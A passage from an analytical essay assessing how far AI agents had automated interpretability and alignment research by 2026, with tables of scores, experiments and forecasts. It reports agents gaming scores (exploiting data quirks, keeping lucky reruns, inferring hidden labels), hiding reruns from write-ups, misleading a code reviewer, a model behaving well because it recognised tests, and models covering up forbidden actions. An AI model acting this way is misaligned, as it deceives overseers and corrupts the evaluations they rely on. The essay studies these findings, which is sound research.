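| More capable explainer | Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, on the same features | 0.70 fuzzing | 0.76 |
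| Easier unit | Neurons to features in Gemma, with the same explainer | 0.62 fuzzing | 0.76 |
| Easier unit | Neurons to searched directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL | 0.147 simulation | 0.718 |
| Trained explainer | Llama 3.1 8B before and after training, on the same features | 0.36 simulation | 0.45 |
| Trained scorer | Prompted to trained simulator, on the same descriptions | 0.38 simulation | 0.61 |
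| More attempts | Auditor's own prompts to 20 or 100 generated ones at a time | About 35% of flaws found | 58% |
| Tools | GPT-4V choosing neurons from fixed images, then with its own experiments | 69.0% accuracy | 83.7% |

The trained simulator affects the extrapolation because it accounts for the difference between 0.61 and 0.38, which is half of the apparent improvement since 2023. The higher score could still be accurate, since a simulator trained for the task may detect good descriptions that a prompted one misses. It may also have learned patterns that mean little to a human reader, which Choi and colleagues list as a risk. In both cases, this part of the increase did not come from better descriptions.

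More attempts also improved Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions, and training the explainer on the highest-scoring ones reduced the number of attempts it needed. This is arguably a gain in capability, since the trained model does better on its first try. But the training relied on a score to select good descriptions, so the same gain is possible only where a usable score exists.

The subject models may also have become easier to explain. Early interpretability researchers closely studied an image model called InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. If newer language models have also become easier to interpret, explanations of their neurons would improve even with a 2023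 explainer model.

The largest gain in the table came from changing the unit, and one of the smallest came from using a more capable explainer. The rise in headline scores is therefore a poor measure of how much AI's research ability has improved. I would not use these gains to rank what matters for future work, because researchers have had far more ways to change the unit and the test than to obtain a much better model.

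### Cost, range of tasks and order of milestones

Some conclusions hold even without a common scale, most clearly that labelling became much cheaper. The price fell from about 13 cents per feature, EleutherAI's estimate for earlier methods, to about 0.7 cents with its own pipeline. Paulo and colleagues estimated that open dictionaries for Gemma 2 alone contain tens of millions of features, and that larger models could require hundreds of millions. Labelling 100 million features would cost about $13 million at the earlier price and $700,000 at the later one, or $20,000 without checking the labels. Label quality was not constant over this period, but the price fell enough to take complete labelling from impractical to affordable.

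The range of tasks also widened, and the milestones came in a definite order:

1. **May 2023:** GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations in a process that people had fixed in advance.
2. **April 2024:** MAIA chose its own experiments on neurons, with people stepping in to correct it.
3. **October 2024:** Explainers matched or slightly beat people on standard scores for labels.
4. **July 2025:** Anthropic's agents found a planted objective in a whole model, though in a minority of runs.
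5. **2026:** Agents tested and revised explanations of circuit components, collected evidence for pre-release audits and helped to investigate a real incident.

This order reflects when researchers first showed each ability, which depends partly on what they chose to try. It does not show that the earlier abilities had become reliable. In 2026, agents still grouped the components of known circuits less well than the human researchers had, even though the agents may have remembered some of the published answers. The list gives no basis for estimating when the next milestone will come, but it does show that more than the scoring changed.

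### Two leading teams change their goals

To form one trend, the results would also have to measure progress toward the same goal, but the goal changed. In 2023, OpenAI wanted to explain every part of a model. By the end of 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams had stopped treating a complete explanation as their main aim.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that progress towards full reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour the team now cared about, which involves large models, long written reasoning and many steps of tool use. They also thought artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so they placed extra value on work that would be useful in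 that time.

Their experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the argument. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with few active features. Accuracy improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a given error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly did not. They still consider the autoencoders useful for finding things nobody was looking for.

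The team now starts from a "proxy task", a test on current models that should track progress towards a larger safety goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognized the tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers were able to fix a broken test while only partly understanding the model.

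Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly worked on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

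One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models had carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so people needed to know why. Lindsey's case is therefore based more on urgent demand for the team's skills, and less on disappointment with the old programme, than Google DeepMind's was.

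Because of these changes, the results can't be read as a single trend in automation. An agent that finds the cause of a cover-up may be more useful than one that labels a million features, but simulation scores don't measure its success. Interest in complete explanations has also fallen, so slow progress on them after 2025 would be weak evidence about what AI could have done with more effort.

### The case for the older programme

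Neither team claims that the older goal is worthless. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and say it need not stop, but they want researchers to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of their position, argues that this standard makes interpretability compete with simpler methods that don't require the extra work of looking inside a model. Researchers would then continue the work that did well on the task, which may not be the work that produced understanding. This worry is reasonable for early-stage science, where a method may need years to beat a simple alternative. But there is also an opposite danger, as in labelling, where researchers improved explanation scores for years without knowing how much understanding they had gained.

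The stronger case for continuing comes from new evidence about neurons. Cammarata argues that the field misread the early examples of polysemantic neurons, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, with agents running experiments on a large scale. Shone and Dunlap, whose work Anthropic published ten days before Lindsey's update, studied what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron is consistent with this, since it outputs the same name each time even though its inputs look unrelated.

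Tigges and colleagues also report that most neurons in Qwen have only one role, or one that matters far more than the others. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If these findings hold for other models, polysemanticity is a smaller obstacle than most researchers assumed when they turned to sparse autoencoders, and it may be possible to explain neurons better than the 2023 scores suggested.

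The main doubt is whether the descriptions hold in unusual situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on the texts researchers use, and points out that the field set out to explain and anticipate behaviour in novel situations. A 2.9% average increase in loss could hide much larger effects on rare prompts, and the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed might matter most there. If so, descriptions that work on ordinary text would fail in the cases an auditor most needs to understand.

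## 2026: direct tests of AI on alignment research

Explaining neurons, features and circuits is only part of alignment research, so explanation scores are at best indirect evidence about the rest. In 2026 researchers tested agents more directly by giving them whole research problems and comparing their results with people's. The agents did very well on alignment problems that came with a score, but badly when they had to match a recent human innovation or decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

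### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was the much larger Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The student learned only from the teacher's labels, many of which were wrong.

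The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (P_student − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

P_student is the student's performance after training with only the weak teacher's help. P_weak is the teacher's own performance, and P_ceiling is the student's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

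The accuracies in that example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, read the others' findings on a shared forum, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, they still reached almost triple the human result. Agents also did worse when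 given a fixed workflow. Those that could organize their own work tended to test an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used a technique from interpretability. Without using any labels, it searches the student's activations for a direction that separates true from false, and it gives more weight to training examples on which that direction agrees with the teacher. Another method keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues considered that idea alien but could follow it. They spent far less time checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, which is consistent with OpenAI's 2022 assumption that alignment research is easier to check than to produce.

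The agents were not obviously cheaper than people. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, they would cost about $16,800, close to what the agents cost. The agents got a far better result, but they also spent seven times as many hours on the problem and were free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. Nobody knows what PGR people would have reached with 800 hours.

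### Transfer and gaming

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to adapt to the test data. Results on new data are therefore better evidence of what they discovered. When the researchers applied the best method to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, it achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code result is still about double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much weaker there.

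Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The model improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The researchers suspected that their way of reading Sonnet's preferences was too crude, and they tried only one idea, so the trial is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale. No other trial in the study could have shown that the methods work at scale.

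Wen and colleagues hope that a good enough method of weak-to-strong supervision could train agents to judge research that has no score, which would extend automation to the rest of the field. The method would have to generalize, because one that depends on the quirks of two small models would not achieve this.

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, some kept the luckiest of many training runs, and some used the server's responses to work out hidden labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries, and that any future use of automated researchers will require people to inspect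 both the methods and the results.

### Ten alignment failures

Two of the same researchers took part in a broader test in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The list includes deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each failure got its own run:

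1. **Survey.** Four agents search the literature and summarize earlier methods.
2. **Proposal.** Each of five other agents chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. **Review.** A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. **Training.** The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
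5. **Scoring.** A separate program tests the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that its general abilities have not suffered.

The five agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, and tried roughly 150 methods per failure. For each benchmark, the program computed the share c of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean:

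score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores 0.43, although the ordinary average is 0.63. If a method makes no progress on one gap, it scores zero, however well it does on the others. This scoring rule stopped the agents from neglecting any benchmark.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then picked the leading method with the best result on that benchmark and tested it further. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations run by Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every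 failure.

The Petri result is the most convincing of these because nobody used Petri to choose the methods. In a separate check, agents that optimized a single benchmark found nothing that generalized, so using several varied benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. The methods transferred more consistently than in April, but the standard was also lower, since any improvement over an untrained model counted as a pass.

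Chen and colleagues came closest to real alignment work when they had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one, a data set of only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

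This comparison favours Sonnet because it optimized for the same kind of audit that measured its success. Anthropic's full training must also address many behaviours outside those ten, and the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, a weaker model got most of the way to a production result on these measures with very little data.

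### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people as a human baseline. The participants had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each participant had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers then implemented the ideas and used them to train the same models.

The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents passed it after 6.4 hours on average, which is about 32 agent-hours for five agents. At the study's figure of $4 per agent-hour, that is roughly $130 in API fees, not counting GPU time.

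However, the agents had a large advantage because they could see how a method scored and try again about 150 times, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, which is a fairer comparison.

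The geometric mean also heavily penalized ideas that nobody could revise. A researcher whose method worked on two benchmarks but not a third got no credit and had no chance to find out why. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not regard the result as a direct contest. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

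In another experiment, the researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The agents therefore seem not to need an experienced researcher to choose their direction on problems of this kind.

Both groups of agents still relied heavily on human ideas from the published literature, which they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they did only one run in each condition. The experiment shows that giving agents one more human idea adds little when they already have the published literature.

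This result is also slightly at odds with the April study, in which vague starting points from people helped a lot. The newer agents had a better model and a survey to draw on, and either could explain why they no longer needed that help. They could also go beyond the existing literature when the researchers required it. In two extra runs that accepted only methods a language model judged to be new, the benchmark scores were as good as before or better. On Petri, the new method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

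The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in a few it had tried to mislead the reviewer about what its method did. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### A scored problem that agents did not solve

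A research problem can be hard for agents even when their results can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. The test involved general machine learning, not alignment. The target was the improvement that human researchers had recently achieved with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could not look up SDPO, and the two main models had finished training before it appeared.

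Each model had 3,000 GPU hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that scored best by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its own. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught took the same form. In Epoch's test, people had to check every claim because of these reruns, which reduces the benefit of automating the work.

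The agents had trouble making a good idea work as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the test was under way, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper.

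Lack of computing power can't explain why these agents failed where the alignment agents succeeded. At half a GPU-hour per method, 150 methods take about 75 GPU-hours, one-fortieth of what Epoch provided. The harder standard of comparison probably explains more. Wen and colleagues' agents had to beat a week of tuning that had left 77% of the gap open, whereas Epoch's had to start from an already strong baseline and match a technique that people published because it worked. Most human researchers would presumably fail that test too, and Epoch did not report testing a group of people on the same task under the same limits.

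Fable 5 did better on a problem with more room for improvement. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that it achieved state-of-the-art results on a well-defined task, training a small image classifier as quickly as possible. The testers liked the task partly because people had worked on it but hadn't optimized it very aggressively. Fable 5 was also very good at gaming the rules.

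### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. In July they reported giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of API credit and GPU time. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups as they would conference submissions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues also used.

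One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced code that reproduces every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas.

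The agents misjudged what the evidence showed. In the work on tables, the agent looked inside the model for signals of changed data. It tested six statistics of its own design, found nothing useful, and presented this as a result about the model's internals in general. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that a "huge leap". In the work on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

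The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which had pointed out much of this, including the six statistics. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither changed direction after the first ten hours. Both stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the reviews, because a model that reliably recognizes bad research could help train a better researcher. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

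Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and already had their own answers to the same questions. However, nearly all the same problems appeared when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The new agent used its budget differently, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving about 100 hours it could not use, according to R&D World.

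In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a position on self-improving AI that could have influenced the study. They tried to limit this influence by recruiting collaborators who disagreed with them and by publishing the reviews. They expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, but doubt that this alone will produce explosive progress in AI. They say it is still unknown how much of frontier research depends on open-ended questions.

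All of these results could soon be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has estimated how much of its research AI does in practice, which experiments on chosen problems can't show. According to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

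The increase in the share is probably more reliable than the share itself. A model rating a related model's work may overstate how much of it that model led, but if it did so equally in both months, the increase was still very large. The estimate does not measure the quality of the work or how much of it concerned alignment.

A share of 26% is also compatible with a modest gain in speed. By the earlier formula for partial automation, it would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The real figure may be higher because AI also speeds up work that people lead. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast.

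### Where the results fall

The tests differ mainly in how much people had decided before the agents began. The last column places each test on the scale of execution, score improvement and open judgement.

| Evidence | What people decided | What AI decided | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Problem, data, score, vague starting points | Methods and experiments | Score improvement, succeeded |
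| Chen and colleagues | Failures, benchmarks, rules | Methods and training data | Score improvement, succeeded |
| Owen and Bye | Score, baseline, target | Method, and when to stop | Score improvement, mostly failed |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Question and budget | Hypotheses, data, conclusions | Execution succeeded, open judgement failed |
| Anthropic's estimate | Supervision of the work | Varied | A mixture, in unknown proportions |

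None of the experiments covers all of open judgement. Even Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that experts already considered worth asking, and the agents never had to decide whether a model was safe.

### What the interpretability record would have predicted

One could have expected these kinds of success from the interpretability results up to 2025 alone. In 2024, Choi and colleagues' explainer beat an expert by making many more attempts at each neuron and keeping the best. The alignment agents outperformed people in much the same way, with a reliable score and far more attempts. The disappointing trial on Sonnet 4 also had a precedent in the neuron explanations that scored above 0.8 and then failed on ordinary sentences.

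The scale of the successes would have been much harder to foresee. The most ambitious agents in the interpretability record by the end of 2025, Anthropic's investigators, found a planted objective in only a minority of runs. No agents in that record had spent days writing training code and improving on each other's methods. Tests of execution gave a better hint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems could reproduce published results from the original code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and had nearly mastered that benchmark fifteen months later.

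The failures were easier to predict from the earlier record. MAIA drew conclusions from too few samples in 2024, and Anthropic's investigators kept to their early hypotheses in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did both in 2026, even though they used much stronger models. Such parallels are easy to pick out afterwards, though, and other people might have read the same record differently.

Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions in advance from twelve of their collaborators, who worked on AI research, evaluation or policy and were judging the models of June 2026. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. A forecaster in 2025 with only neuron labels and early auditing agents to go on would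 probably have underestimated the agents' engineering ability even more.

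## What the record implies for forecasts

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company at some point in 2027. None of the methods they list uses interpretability results. But someone who has watched AI go from labelling neurons to auditing whole models might expect it to take over alignment research just as soon. That argument needs four premises:

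1. AI became much better at interpretability work between 2023 and 2026.
2. Interpretability is a fair sample of alignment research.
3. The improvement will continue.
4. Nothing else will become the bottleneck.

If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration, and some premises are much more doubtful than others. A false premise would make the interpretability record a poor reason to expect automation soon, but it wouldn't show that automation is far off.

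Automated interpretability has improved. In 2023 GPT-4 filled in steps of a fixed procedure, and by 2026 agents were choosing their own experiments and working on a problem for days. The speed of the improvement is unknown because the scores don't form one trend. The record therefore supports a forecast that AI will do more of this work than it does now, but not a forecast of when.

### Interpretability as a sample of alignment research

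Carlsmith's essay gives the clearest reason to doubt that interpretability is a fair sample of alignment research. He counts circuit analysis as empirical alignment research, which he thinks is about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. His examples of conceptual research include describing how AI could become dangerous, defining agency formally, and writing safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. People have to rely on this conceptual work before any experiment can show whether it is right.

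A sample with too many checkable problems makes agents look better than they are. Suppose they solve 80% of the problems that experiments can check and 20% of the others. If 90% of interpretability problems are checkable, agents will solve 74% of them. If only half of all alignment problems are checkable, agents will solve 50% of all alignment problems. These numbers are invented, but in the 2026 experiments on whole research problems, agents also did best where a program could score the result.

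Carlsmith replies that even if agents can automate only the empirical part, they could use it to find better ways of judging the rest. He suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and asking the AI to work on the same problems. Physicists who don't know string theory would judge its answers with the help of other AIs, for instance by listening to two of them debate. If the physicists could pick out the answers that match the real results, the same technique might help people judge alignment research that they can't evaluate unaided. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find the ones they had missed.

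He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build an alignment MVP ("minimum viable product", Leike's term), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Major conceptual advances might come afterwards, with the AI's help.

One commenter who replied to Carlsmith doubted that any amount of effort could close the gap. The commenter argued that capabilities research can eventually be checked against something objective, such as revenue or the number of chips produced, while alignment can only be assessed by fallible human judgement. Capabilities research might therefore be inherently easier to automate. Carlsmith concedes part of this, because a failed training run wastes some of a company's time and money, but there might be no second chance after a mistake in a safety case. If the commenter is right, a forecast for automating AI research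 in general will be too early for alignment research.

### A 2023 forecast about GPT-6

Soon after OpenAI published its neuron explanations in 2023, a commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that GPT-6 would probably be able to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. The commenter thought this would be close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Another commenter doubted the task was possible, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

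GPT-6 now exists, but nobody has published a test of the prediction. Outsiders can't run one, because they can't record GPT-6's activations. Cost is probably not the reason OpenAI hasn't published one. Explaining ten million neurons would cost $460,000 at the 4.6 cents per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid in 2024. Using GPT-6 as the explainer would cost more.

The prediction would almost certainly fail if read literally, since one badly explained neuron would refute it. If it were loosened to cover only the average neuron, the outcome would depend on the simulator, since Choi and colleagues' descriptions would have passed with one simulator and failed with the other. The closest result since then is the average of 0.45 that Llama 3.1 8B reached when Li and colleagues trained it to explain its own features rather than neurons.

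The commenter's guess about what would accompany such explanations has proved less accurate. By late 2026, AI was contributing heavily to developing better AI, although no model had explained all its own neurons. Anyone relying on high neuron scores to warn of self-improvement would have missed it.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The best evidence that AI will keep improving comes from outside interpretability. On 5 November METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

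The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives almost the same figure, 1.72. They then used several methods to forecast the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

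| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to software research from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
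| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from a model that failed to predict the speed-up. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times by November 2026. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The model deserves less trust after an error this large, though it erred by predicting progress that was too slow.

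Earlier forecasts from the same group also depended a lot on judgement. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main measure was METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this judgement alone would move the date from a simple extrapolation about six months earlier.

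By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were saying in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had a huge weakness, because it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The group's scenario *AI 2027*, which described progress from 2025 through 2027, gives a partial check on the group's record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These results are compatible because they measure different things.

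These forecasts cover AI research in general. A company might prefer AI researchers to human ones because they improve its products faster, yet be unable to tell whether their alignment work is any good. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause or a large slowdown. They see an early date as a reason to expect alignment research to fall behind.

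### What remains slow

The remaining premise is that nothing else becomes the bottleneck. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of research time by a factor of *s*, and everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 30% of the work instant, *p*/*s* falls to zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one for partial automation. The work as a whole then goes only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. The inputs in the table are illustrative.

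| Share of research time affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Doing 60% of the work twice as fast saves as much time as doing 30% of it instantly. This is a problem for forecasts based on a single impressive ability. If labelling features took 2% of alignment researchers' time, automating it completely would speed up their work by only about 2%, however good the labels were.

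Running the formula backwards gives a rough check on METR's estimate. A speed-up of 1.7 is possible only if AI affects at least 1 − 1/1.7, or 41%, of the work. The real share would have to be higher, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI doesn't replace. Anthropic put the share that Claude led at only 26% in August. That figure leaves out AI's help with work that people lead, and METR's assessment ran until the end of October, so the two estimates may be compatible. But they used very different methods, and either could be wrong.

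Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* mentions an informal poll from about November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff, the tools must have been multiplying it by at least 1.11 to 1.33 (1/0.9 to 1/0.75). The poll predates the models of 2026, and managers may be poor judges of their teams' productivity. Still, this multiplier is much smaller than one might guess given that Claude was writing almost all the research code.

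Leike's team spends a small share of its time on decisions of taste, but that share would grow as AI sped up everything else. Suppose these decisions take 5% of the time and AI makes the other 95% of the work ten times as fast. Research would then speed up 6.9 times, and decisions of taste would take 34% of the new total. If people also had to spend 10% of the original time checking the agents' work, the total speed-up would fall to 4.1 times. Such checking is needed because agents in several of the 2026 experiments exaggerated or gamed their results.

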